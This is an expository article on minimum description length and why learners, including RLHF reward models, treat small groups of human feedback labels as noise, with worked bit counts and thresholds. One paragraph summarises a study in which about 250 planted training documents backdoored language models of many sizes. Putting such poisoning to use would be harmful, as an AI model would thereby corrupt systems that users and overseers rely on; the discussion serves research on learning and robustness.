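# When a preference for simple hypotheses makes a learner discount human feedback

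## What does it mean for a learner to treat feedback as noise?

Machine learning systems often learn what to do from human judgements. A person marks a system's output as acceptable or unacceptable, or picks the better of two answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system's predictions to better match these judgements. The match is rarely complete. People make mistakes, misunderstand and disagree with one another, so a system that reproduced every judgement would also reproduce the mistakes. The usual statistical remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses and accept that they will not fit a few data points, which in this case are judgements that people gave the system.

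Suppose a company trains a model to judge replies to customers' questions. Its reviewers supply 1,000 feedback labels, each either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Nearly all the labels fit the short rule that replies under 100 words are acceptable and longer ones are not. A handful approve long replies, all of them about medicines. The model could learn the short rule and disregard the handful, or learn the rule with an exception for medicines.

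The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, turns this choice into arithmetic. In its simplest version, as Grünwald sets it out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest total of

L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H), the description length of the hypothesis, is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down in a fixed code. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains this two-part code as a message from Alice, who knows the labels, to Bob, who has the same replies without labels. Alice sends Bob a rule, then whatever else he needs to recover the labels exactly. If the rule is good, she only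 has to add a case-by-case list of its errors. The learner has treated those errors as noise.

### Counting the bits

A batch of 32 replies that happens to include three of the awkward labels is short enough to write out. Put the 16 short replies first and the 16 long ones after them, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable:

1111111111111111 0000010000100100

Copying out the string takes 32 bits. Suppose the length rule takes 8 bits in the code that Alice and Bob share. The rule predicts sixteen 1s and then sixteen 0s, which is wrong in three places, so Alice must send three corrections. She uses 5 bits to give the number of corrections and 5 more for the position of each, since 5 bits can identify one of 32 positions. Alternatively, she can add an exception to the rule, "except that long replies about medicines are acceptable". Suppose the exception takes K = 20 bits to state. She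 then has nothing to correct, but she still needs 5 bits to tell Bob that the number of corrections is zero.

| Message | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, labels copied out | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Length rule, three listed exceptions | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Length rule plus exception rule | 28 | 5 | 33 |

An MDL learner picks the 28-bit message. It rejects the exception rule, even though the rule fits every label, because the rule adds 20 bits to the message and removes only 15. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the general principle that the shortest two-part code includes a regularity only as far as describing it takes fewer bits than it saves on the irregular remainder. With enough additional labels about medicines, the learner would adopt the exception rule, and the next section works out how many. It would also do so under a suitable weighting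 of the two parts of the message, which a learner can set through a compression weight λ (plain MDL has λ = 1).

The 8 and the 20 are assumptions, and the result depends on them. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which puts the whole procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". If the shared code had a compact way of saying "about medicines", so that the exception took 14 bits, the last row would come to 27 and the learner would adopt the exception. But Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the best totals under any two universal codes, those general enough to express every computable regularity, differ by no more than a constant that does not depend on the data. That constant is negligible for a large dataset, but with three labels and a margin of 5 bits it could easily determine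 whether the learner adopts the exception. Whether a learner ignores a small group of labels therefore depends partly on what it could already express in few bits before any feedback arrived.

### Structure and noise

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed dividing data this way in 1974, in a kind of statistics that separates meaningful information from noise without assuming any probabilities. Vitányi illustrates the division with a record of astronomical observations. The record's shortest description has one part that states the laws of gravity and another that accounts for measurement errors.

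Kolmogorov's models are sets of possible data strings. It takes some number of bits to describe a set, and then log₂ of the set's size to say which member is the actual data. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point to two useless extremes. The set of all strings of the right length is trivial to describe and explains nothing. The set that contains only the observed string leaves nothing over, but describing it means copying out the data. For the batch above, a sensible set lies in between: all the strings that depart from the length rule in exactly three places. There are 4,960 of them, so choosing one takes 12.3 bits. (Alice's 15 bits for three positions were a little wasteful, because the order of the corrections carries no information.)

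Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, analyse the curve that connects these extremes. Kolmogorov's structure function takes a limit on the number of bits in the model and gives the number of further bits needed to specify the data under the best model within that limit. The curve drops steeply wherever a few more bits of model capture a real regularity. Eventually it falls by just one bit for each bit added, and from there on the added bits only record noise. The simplest model on that last stretch is the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures all the regularities that save more bits than they take to state, and nothing more. It has to be the simplest because, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes, a hypothesis that allows only the observed data also always achieves the minimal total of model and data bits, so a short total does not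 by itself separate structure from noise.

Feedback can be true even if a learner treats it as noise. On Rissanen's view, as Grünwald presents it, noise is the number of bits left over under the current model, and nobody can ever rule out that a different model would compress the same data well. What counts as noise also depends on the learner's computing power. A short program can stretch a small secret key into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that nearly all of such a string counts as random for a learner with limited computing time.

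A learner can treat facts as noise because it lacks the capacity to store them. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe the training of a large language model as a two-part code, in which facts beyond the model's capacity fall into the same remainder as unpredictable variation. In their experiments, models of a given size failed to learn facts that appeared less often than some threshold, even with sufficient training, though those facts were just as correct as the ones the models learned.

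So "noise" here means "not worth a rule" rather than "false". Grünwald similarly describes the general preference for simplicity as a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. But the two meanings have the same effect when the model judges a new reply. Alice's list of corrections covers 32 old replies. When a new customer asks about a medicine, the list has no entry for that question, so only the length rule applies. The model then rejects the long reply, just as it would if someone had examined the three labels and found them mistaken.

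### Prediction loss as code length

The standard way to train a neural network is to minimise log loss, not to write lists of exceptions. If the network assigns probability p to the label that occurred, the loss for that label is −log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that for language models, whose labels are the next word or word fragment, minimising log loss is the same as minimising the length of a lossless encoding. A technique called arithmetic coding converts the predicted probabilities into such an encoding. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the resulting codeword is at most 2 bits longer than the log loss of the whole text.

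Suppose the learner assumes that the batch of 32 labels has a noise rate η of 0.1, meaning that one label in ten differs at random from what the rule of the supervisor (the person or weaker model supplying the labels) would give. It then predicts each label with 90 per cent confidence. A label that fits the length rule takes 0.15 bits to encode, and one that contradicts it takes 3.32. The 29 that fit and the 3 that don't take 14.4 bits in total, fewer than the explicit list took, and adding a 20-bit exception to the rule would still use more bits than it saved. The learner treats the 3 labels as noise by keeping the length rule and leaving their loss high.

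Log loss covers only one of the two terms, though, and leaves out L(H). *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that ranks language models by how well they compress text, explicitly excludes the bits needed to store the model's parameters, and so does ordinary training. When L(H) isn't counted, a large enough network can memorise all the medicine labels, including the misclicks. Yang and colleagues note that modern networks can memorise their whole training sets but generalise anyway, and that researchers still dispute whether simplicity explains this.

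Their own contribution is a way to measure what a network has learned without writing down its parameters. In a prequential code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Before each block, she and Bob train identical networks on the labels already sent and use them to encode the next ones. Bob can reconstruct the final network, so Alice never has to send it. The network's complexity is measured by how many more bits she sends than she would have needed to encode the labels with the finished network. On two standard image datasets, this excess had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test error. This suggests that trained networks have something like a description length, even though the training objective doesn't penalize it.

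Small problems with a known answer show most clearly how far ordinary training departs from MDL. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from networks that solve a task exactly and let a search procedure modify them. One task was to predict strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The exact network for this task takes 139 bits to describe. With an MDL penalty, the search returned a network of the same size, but with only a cap on size, it moved to a 430-bit network that encoded the training data in 1,488 bits instead of 1,532. The new network therefore took 291 more bits to describe but saved only 44 bits on the data, and its loss on test strings was 13 per cent above the optimum. The two common penalties on the size of a network's weights also let the network grow, to 460 bits under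 one and 600 under the other.

Adding the missing term to the training objective is difficult because gradient descent needs a smooth surface. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the MDL objective around an optimal network and finds it highly irregular. Shaw and colleagues constructed a smooth version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their objective favoured a simple solution that they had built by hand, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it. Real networks may therefore memorise labels that MDL would treat as noise, or treat as noise a group of labels whose short explanation they never found.

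### Reward models

Language models get much of their human feedback through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which scores how much people would like an answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

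Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning with comparisons as the labels, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) observes. The arithmetic above therefore applies here too. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 points higher, the label "A is better than B" takes 0.18 bits to encode and the opposite label takes 3.07. A reward model can fail to explain a few scattered 3-bit labels and still fit the rest well. In the last step, the language model trains against the scores, not the comparisons, so a judgement that had no effect on the reward model cannot affect the language model's behaviour.

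### Why a label may contradict a simple rule

The three medicine labels could have different causes. The reviewers may have misclicked, which would be random error, a mistake that no feature of the case predicts. Or they may not have understood the pharmacology and approved anything that looked thorough. That would be systematic error, a mistake that follows a rule, so someone who knew the rule could predict it. The labels might also be right, because people who ask about medicines may really want the full list of side effects, however long it is. That would be an unusual preference, which is genuine but applies to few cases or belongs to few people.

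In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build a statistical model of labelling around similar distinctions. In their fact-checking example, a labeller marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another because of a passing lapse. Lacking medical knowledge, the same labeller marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures false both times. They also extend the model to tasks such as recognising hate speech, where the correct label may differ from person to person.

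Description length can separate random errors from systematic errors and unusual preferences, but it can't separate the last two from each other. Random errors follow no rule, so listing them individually remains the shortest option no matter how many accumulate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among labellers, makes a similar distinction, that a model can learn variation if it is systematic but not if it is random. Systematic errors and unusual preferences are both learnable. The exception for medicines takes 20 bits to state whether the reviewers were fooled or well informed, and it explains the same labels in both cases. With only three of those labels in the batch, the learner lists them with the misclicks in either case.

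Mistakes seem to account for a minority of conflicting labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure labelling error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted such conflicts by hand and found that people disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, and when a model should refuse. Disagreement between people is an imperfect proxy for labels that break a simple rule, since all the reviewers can make the same mistake. But the figures make error a poor default explanation for a label that doesn't fit the rule.

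## How many labels does it take before an exception is learned?

Three labels were too few to make a 20-bit exception for medicines worthwhile. We can use the standard two-part code to calculate how many labels would be enough for this or any other exception. The figures below come from that calculation, not from any one paper.

### The exception condition

Suppose a learner has a general rule and could add an exception that reverses the rule's answer in certain cases. The exception takes K bits to state, and m of the labels fall under it. The supervisor follows the exception, apart from random errors at a known rate η, so on average (1 − η)m of these labels agree with the exception and ηm agree with the general rule.

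Adding the exception lowers the number of labels the learner's rule disagrees with from (1 − η)m to ηm, a reduction of (1 − 2η)m.

A learner that assumes a noise rate of η predicts each label with probability 1 − η. A label that agrees with the prediction takes log₂(1/(1 − η)) bits to encode, and one that disagrees takes log₂(1/η). Turning a disagreement into an agreement saves the difference, log₂((1 − η)/η). At η = 0.1 this is 3.17 bits. The learner adopts the exception when the total saving is larger than the weighted length of the exception:

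m(1 − 2η) · log₂((1 − η)/η) > λK.

With λ = 1, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Noise rate η | Bits saved per disagreement removed | Bits saved per label, on average | Labels needed for K = 20 | Labels needed for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.63 | 6.50 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 41 | 205 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 171 | 855 |

At a noise rate of 0.1, the company's model needs about eight labels on long replies about medicines before it adopts the exception. Raising λ raises every threshold in proportion.

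These figures are averages, and near the threshold chance affects whether the learner adopts the exception. With K = 100 and η = 0.1, fewer than 32 labels are never enough, even if all of them agree with the exception. With 40 labels, the learner adopts the exception in about 63 per cent of datasets, and with 50 labels in about 98 per cent. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, note that when label noise is purely random, as it is here, plain MDL eventually finds the right rule. But no fixed number of labels is enough for every rule, because K has no upper limit.

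### Does anything really learn this way?

Researchers have used the same calculation to study language. English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store", and children learn such restrictions even though adults rarely correct them. Hsu and Chater (2010), in *Probabilistic language acquisition*, treat the restriction as an addition to a simpler grammar. It makes the grammar longer but saves bits each time the construction comes up. Using a corpus of 385 million words, they estimated how many years of exposure a speaker would need to learn each of 17 restrictions. Some would take only a few years, but others would take longer than a human life, including the restriction against "Which team do you wanna win?", which would take 3,800 years.

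Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, explain that the rule's complexity and the saving per occurrence determine how many occurrences a learner needs, and that the construction's frequency determines how long the learner takes to encounter them. They report a test on 200 native speakers. The more learnable a restriction was by this calculation, the more sharply speakers distinguished the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one. The correlation across 15 constructions was 0.67, a moderate fit, and the calculation depends on how the grammar is written down.

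The evidence for neural networks is closer to the present question. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark from a bank of patterns. A network had to memorise the bank to use the watermark, so a larger bank made that strategy's description longer. The researchers estimated each strategy's description length with a prequential code, as Yang and colleagues did, and used the estimates to calculate how many training images it should take before one strategy replaced another.

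The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points at which trained networks changed strategy. This is good evidence that the trade-off applies even to networks whose training objective doesn't count the bits of the hypothesis. But the networks switched gradually, relying on a mixture of clues near the crossover, whereas an ideal MDL learner would switch all at once. The experiment also used clues that the researchers could separate cleanly, while real feedback contains many overlapping patterns that each predict the labels a little.

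### The number of labels matters, not their share

The condition contains m but not the total number of labels. If 40 labels are enough to establish an exception in a dataset of 1,000, they are also enough in a dataset of a million. The other 999,960 labels get the same predictions with or without the exception, so they don't affect whether it is worth adding.

When the learner has to estimate the noise rate from the data, a larger dataset even makes an exception slightly easier to learn. Zhu and Srebro analyse a code of this kind, whose length depends on the number of errors, with no noise rate assumed in advance. With 1,000 labels and a true noise rate of 0.1, this code raises the threshold for a 100-bit exception from 40 labels to about 43, because the learner at first attributes some of the unexplained labels to a higher noise rate. With a million labels, the increase disappears. If the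 labels outside the exception contain no errors, listing ten exceptional labels takes 78 bits in a dataset of 1,000 and 178 bits in a dataset of a million, so a 100-bit exception is worth adding only in the larger dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers planted documents in the training data that taught a model to behave abnormally in one specific circumstance. About 250 documents had much the same effect on models with 600 million parameters as on models with 13 billion, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more ordinary text. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). The study examined deliberate sabotage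 rather than human feedback, but the planted behaviour had the form of an exception rule.

The condition assumes that the learner can always add another K bits. A model with a fixed capacity may have to drop other information to store them, in which case the exception's share of the training data matters a great deal. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above 30 per cent, its accuracy on them began to rise steadily.

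Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Each bit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the loss most, and if nearly all the data is web text, the best use of a bit is nearly always to predict web text. The exception condition therefore becomes stricter, because a bit used to encode an exception must reduce the loss by more than it would elsewhere. The reduction available elsewhere grows with the amount of other data, so the number of labels an exception needs grows too. One of their remedies was to discard some of the biographies at random, so that the remaining ones appeared more often. The model then memorised more biographies in total.

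These results are compatible if the behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted took few bits to learn, whereas 320,000 biographies take many. Whether a large model learns an exception with a short description should therefore depend mostly on the number of examples, while whether a small model learns a long list of individual facts should depend on their share of the training data.

The exception's share of the labels also affects whether anyone notices that the model has learned it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule which saves bits on a small fraction of cases lowers the average loss by only the saving per case times that fraction. For 40 labels in a million at η = 0.1, learning the exception lowers the average loss by about 0.0001 bits per label, so a developer can't tell from the average loss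 whether the model has learned it.

### Noisier supervisors, more labels

The number of labels needed rises steeply with the noise rate. Some noisy labels contradict the exception too, so learning it removes fewer disagreements overall. Each disagreement removed also saves fewer bits, because errors are less surprising to a learner that expects many of them. The total saving is the product of these two quantities, and both shrink toward zero as η approaches 0.5. A 100-bit exception therefore needs 3,455 labels at a noise rate of 0.45, and no number of labels is enough at 0.5.

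The saving per disagreement depends on the noise rate that the learner assumes, not on the true rate. If supervisors err 1 per cent of the time but the learner assumes 30 per cent, a 100-bit exception takes 84 labels to learn, instead of the 16 it would take if the learner assumed the true rate. The learner can therefore need far more labels from a careful minority of reviewers if it assumes that they err as often as a careless majority. In the opposite case, with a true rate of 30 per cent and an assumed rate of 1 per cent, the learner adopts a genuine exception after 38 labels instead of 205. But it also treats every random error as 6.6 bits of evidence for some exception, so it will adopt exceptions that fit only mistakes.

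The right noise rate is hard to find. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) observes that the true rates are unavailable in most real applications, and that choosing a rate by its performance on held-out data assumes error-free labels are available for testing. It also describes models in which the error rate varies from case to case as more realistic than models with a single rate. If reviewers make more mistakes about medicines than about deliveries, a learner that uses one rate for everything will give the medicine labels too much weight and the delivery labels too little.

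### Errors and preferences meet the same condition

The condition contains only the length of the exception, the number of labels it covers, the noise rate and the compression weight, so whether the exception is right makes no difference. If a systematic error and an unusual preference have the same length K and cover the same number of labels m, the learner adopts both or neither. At η = 0.1, the medicine exception needs eight labels whether the reviewers were right or fooled.

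Donoway and colleagues show that if labels are drawn at random, with no connection between the training and test labels, a model absorbs no generalisable information from them in expectation. It may memorise them, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore protects against misclicks, and against systematic errors that are too rare or too complicated to reach the threshold, but not against a common mistake with a short description. At K = 100 and η = 0.1, a mistake that affects 400 labels easily meets the condition, while an equally complex preference that appears in 12 labels does not.

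Whether a learner picks up an error or a preference first depends on which is shorter to state. Suppose a preference takes 40 bits to state, an error takes 200, and each affects 1 per cent of the labels. At η = 0.1, the learner needs 16 labels affected by the preference to learn it, or about 1,600 labels in total. It needs 79 affected by the error, or about 7,900 in total. Between 1,600 and 7,900 labels, the learner has learned the preference but not the error, so collecting more feedback eventually makes it worse by teaching it the error too. If the error is the shorter of the two, the learner picks it up first and needs more feedback to learn the preference.

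Marty and colleagues observed a window of this kind. When the watermarks predicted the training labels better than the digits' shapes did, networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to relying on the watermarks as the data grew. The watermarks would have been useless on images from a new source, so limiting the data in that experiment protected the network from a complicated but unreliable clue.

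Testing the model on more labels from the same supervisors won't reveal the problem. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* warns that high accuracy on such a test may only show that a method has fitted the systematic errors very well, because the same errors are in the test labels. A model that has learned to approve impressive-sounding nonsense about medicines will score better on the company's held-out labels than one that hasn't.

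### K depends on what the learner already represents

K depends on the learner as much as on the exception. At η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the learner needs about 40 more labels for every additional 100 bits of K. With the code that states the medicine exception in 14 bits instead of 20, it needs six labels rather than eight.

If switching to another universal code added 100 bits to the description of a 100-bit exception, learning it would take 79 labels instead of 40. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that, for language, the choice of representation doesn't affect the mathematical guarantees but is crucial to whether learning is feasible in practice.

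Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text, is the main reason K can be small. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already absorbed much of the structure it needs, so complex solutions have shorter descriptions and can be learned from fewer examples. They offer this as an implication of their theory and did not test it.

In the extreme case, which Donoway and colleagues describe, a single example is enough to identify a rule, because the model already represents a set of possible rules and only one of them predicts that example's label. They call this eliciting an ability, as opposed to teaching a new one. Their calculation assumes no noise. If the labels are noisy and the model already has 1,024 candidate exceptions that it treats as equally likely, specifying one of them takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The exception condition then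 requires two labels at η = 0.01 and four at η = 0.1.

Teaching can take far longer, even when each part of the rule is simple. In another of their idealised models, a learner has to see at least one example of every concept before it can generalise. For example, the right answer about medicines might depend on which of 50 equally common classes of drug the question is about. If the model knows none of these classes, it needs about 225 labels on average to see each one at least once, because the last few are slow to turn up.

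Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a feature affects a fine-tuned model's decisions: how easily the feature can be extracted from the model after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. These correspond roughly to K and m. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that reinforcement learning also favors features that are easier to extract.

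Two preferences with equally good evidence can therefore need very different numbers of labels. A handful may be enough to establish a preference that resembles something common in the pretraining text, while one that depends on a distinction that pretraining never required may need hundreds. The same applies to mistakes. A popular misconception may take only a few labels to learn, because it is likely to be common in the pretraining text.

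### K depends on computing power

A rule can be short but still take too much computation to find or apply. In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's theory, a rule's length is the length of the shortest program for it, however long that program takes to run, but actual learners have limited time.

Finzi and colleagues define a version of the two-part code for such learners. Let T be a limit on running time and X a source of data. Among all the programs P that assign probabilities to the data within the limit, choose the one that minimises

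|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. Call the winner P*. Its length is the structural information S_T(X) = |P*|, which Finzi and colleagues name epiplexity. The average number of bits it leaves unexplained is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. A similar definition covers labels when the learner already has the inputs. S_T measures how much of the feedback a learner with time T would put into rules, and H_T how much it would write off as noise.

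The dependence on T is clearest for pseudorandom generators, the programs mentioned earlier that stretch a secret key into a random-looking string. No test running in polynomial time can distinguish their output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. (Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.) Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though much of modern cryptography relies on the conjecture that they do.

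Suppose a perverse supervisor labels a million replies by copying the output of a pseudorandom generator run on a 128-bit key. A learner with unlimited time could try every key until one reproduced the labels. Its hypothesis, the generator plus the key, would take perhaps 1,000 bits and account for every label. For learners restricted to polynomial time, the theorem of Finzi and colleagues implies that H_T is close to its maximum of a million bits and S_T is close to a small constant. The generator runs quickly for anyone who has the key, but working out the key from the labels is infeasible. More labels don't help such a learner, because it still can't find the short rule that produces them.

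Human feedback is nothing like the output of a cipher, but the output of much simpler rules can also look like noise to a learner. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are just 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to name one. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They quickly mastered rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and kept improving on rule 54 throughout training. They made no progress on rule 30, although the starting row completely determined the answer. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps, a model did learn to predict rule 30 forwards, but it could not fully recover the starting row from the result. The same short rule can be learnable or indistinguishable from noise, depending on how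 much computation it takes to get from what the learner sees to what it must predict.

Finzi and colleagues say that S_T typically rises and H_T falls as computing power increases, though there are exceptions. A stronger learner can therefore find evidence for a rule in labels that a weaker one treats as noise.

Reviewers might approve a long reply only when it warns about an interaction between the medicine in question and another that the customer mentioned earlier. A model that can't recognise interactions finds no pattern in these approvals, so it keeps the length rule. A model that knows pharmacology can encode the exception in a few bits and needs only a few labels to adopt it. But the reviewers might also confuse two classes of drug with similar names and reject correct warnings about one of them. The weaker model can't tell the classes apart either, so it discounts these labels too.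 The stronger model can learn exactly which correct warnings the reviewers reject, and may then reject them too. Researchers have tested this possibility by training language models on deliberately false answers.

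## How strong should the preference for simplicity be?

Most of the thresholds so far assume a compression weight λ of 1. The larger λ is, the more slowly a learner adopts exceptions, so λ largely determines how much feedback the learner discounts. Zhu and Srebro worked out how λ affects the learner's errors for values from zero to infinity.

Their learner receives n labels and considers every rule h that gets at most half of them wrong. If h gets k labels wrong, the learner needs log₂ C(n, k) bits to specify which ones, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It picks the rule that minimises

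λL(h) + log₂ C(n, k).

For large n, the second term is close to nH(k/n), where H is the binary entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(p) is the average number of bits needed to record whether an event of probability p happened. For example, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so recording which 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong takes about 4,690 bits.

### Plain MDL can fit the noise

λ = 1 looks like the natural choice, because the total is then the length of an actual message. But in 2004 Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that plain MDL can settle on a bad rule and stay there. In some problems its error rate never comes down to that of the best rule available, however much data it gets, and even if the best rule has a very short description.

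This happens when the learner's noise model is wrong. The code above treats errors as equally likely in every case. Suppose reviewers never err on easy replies, which make up 60 per cent of the total, but err on a quarter of the hard ones, so the correct rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels. Suppose also that the learner's code contains infinitely many other rules, each of which matches the labels on easy replies but does no better than chance on hard ones, and so disagrees with 20 per cent of new labels.

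With 10,000 labels, the correct rule takes a few bits to state, plus about 4,690 bits to record where the labels differ from it. About 4,000 of the replies are hard, so any one coin-tossing rule matches every label with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. But the list of these rules is endless, so one that matches every label should appear around position 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. Stating that position takes a little over 4,000 bits, and the rule needs no corrections. Its message is more than 600 bits shorter than the correct rule's, so the learner picks it and doubles its error rate. More data doesn't help, because both messages grow in proportion to the number of labels, which widens the gap.

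The learner in this example has chosen a 4,000-bit rule that by luck matches every label, including all the reviewers' mistakes, so it has not discounted any feedback. Plain MDL goes wrong here because its preference for simplicity is too weak.

Grünwald and Langford describe another way the noise model can be wrong, in which some combination of the other rules would predict better than the best single rule. They argue that such misspecification is very hard to avoid in classification, because the person building the model often has no idea how the noise arises. That seems right for human feedback, where reviewers surely make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones.

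The same reasoning gives the size of the worst possible error. Let η be the error rate of the best simple rule, whatever the cause of its errors, and suppose that every other rule disagrees with each label independently with probability q. One of these rules matches all n labels with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the first to do so sits near position (1 − q)⁻ⁿ, which takes n log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits to state. It beats the best rule if this is less than nH(η), which is the case for any q below

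1 − 2^(−H(η)).

Zhu and Srebro prove an upper limit on plain MDL's error rate with unlimited data, which holds for any code and any source of labels. If the best simple rule errs 5 per cent of the time, plain MDL's error rate can reach about 18 per cent. If the best rule errs 10 or 20 per cent of the time, it can reach about 28 or 39 per cent. Grünwald and Langford's original construction reached 14, 23 and 36 per cent for the same three cases, and they had no upper limit for MDL. The error rate can grow by a larger factor when the labels are more accurate. With 1 per cent noise, it can reach 5.4 per cent, more than five times the best rule's.

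### From λ = 0 to λ = n

The table gives the worst-case limiting error, calculated from Zhu and Srebro's formulas, when the best simple rule errs 10 per cent of the time.

| Compression weight λ | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| Tends to 0 as n grows | 100% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |
| Grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n | 10% |
| Stays above 10n | 50% |

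As λ tends to 0, the learner accepts any rule that fits every label, however long, and that rule can be wrong about every new case. For a fixed λ below 1, the limit on the error rate is 1 − 2^(−H(η)/λ), which is better than a coin toss only if H(η) is less than λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, the noise rate η must be below 11 per cent.

At any fixed λ of 1 or more, the learner always does better than chance but can do worse than the best rule. Above 1, a rule that fits all the noise is too long for the learner to choose, but it may choose one that fits some of the noise. At λ = 2, the worst such rule gets only 3.8 per cent of the training labels wrong but 17 per cent of new ones.

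The learner is certain to reach the best rule's error rate only if λ keeps growing as the data grows. Let K be the length of the best rule. Up to a constant factor, which increases as η approaches 50 per cent, Zhu and Srebro bound the learner's expected excess error by

1/λ + λ(K + log n)/n + √(log³n / n).

The first term bounds the error from fitting noise and shrinks as λ rises. The second grows with λ, because a stronger preference for simplicity makes the learner more likely to reject the best rule as too long. The bound is lowest when λ is about √(n/(K + log n)), which is why the usual recommendation is a λ of order √n. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that a learning method with roughly this balance, which adds a penalty proportional to √(length/n) to each hypothesis's error rate, reaches the best error rate.

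If λ grows in proportion to n, with a large enough constant, the learner stops responding to the labels. Zhu and Srebro's proof uses two rules, a good one that takes 3.32 bits to state and a bad one that takes 0.15 bits. When λ is above 10n, the 3.17-bit difference counts for more than 31n bits, while fitting the n labels better can gain at most n bits. The learner therefore keeps the bad rule whatever labels the supervisors give it. Zhu and Srebro don't determine what happens when λ is between n/log n and 10n.

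These are worst cases over every possible code, and a learner may never meet anything like them. Grünwald and Langford's example depends on infinitely many unrelated rules, each described in barely more bits than it takes to write its position in the list. If the code used twice as many bits for each position, their argument would show a limiting error of only about 12 per cent at η = 0.1, instead of 23. The problem disappears if the family of rules is simple enough, for example if it is finite. So the results show that plain MDL doesn't itself prevent overfitting, but not that it usually overfits.

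### If the errors really are random

None of these constructions has noise that is purely random error around the best possible rule. When the noise is of that kind, plain MDL eventually finds the best rule, but no single time limit holds for all such problems, even those whose best rule takes only 3.32 bits to state. Across all such problems, they bound the limiting error by 2η(1 − η), or 18 per cent at η = 0.1. They don't know whether the error can be that high, or what happens at other values of λ.

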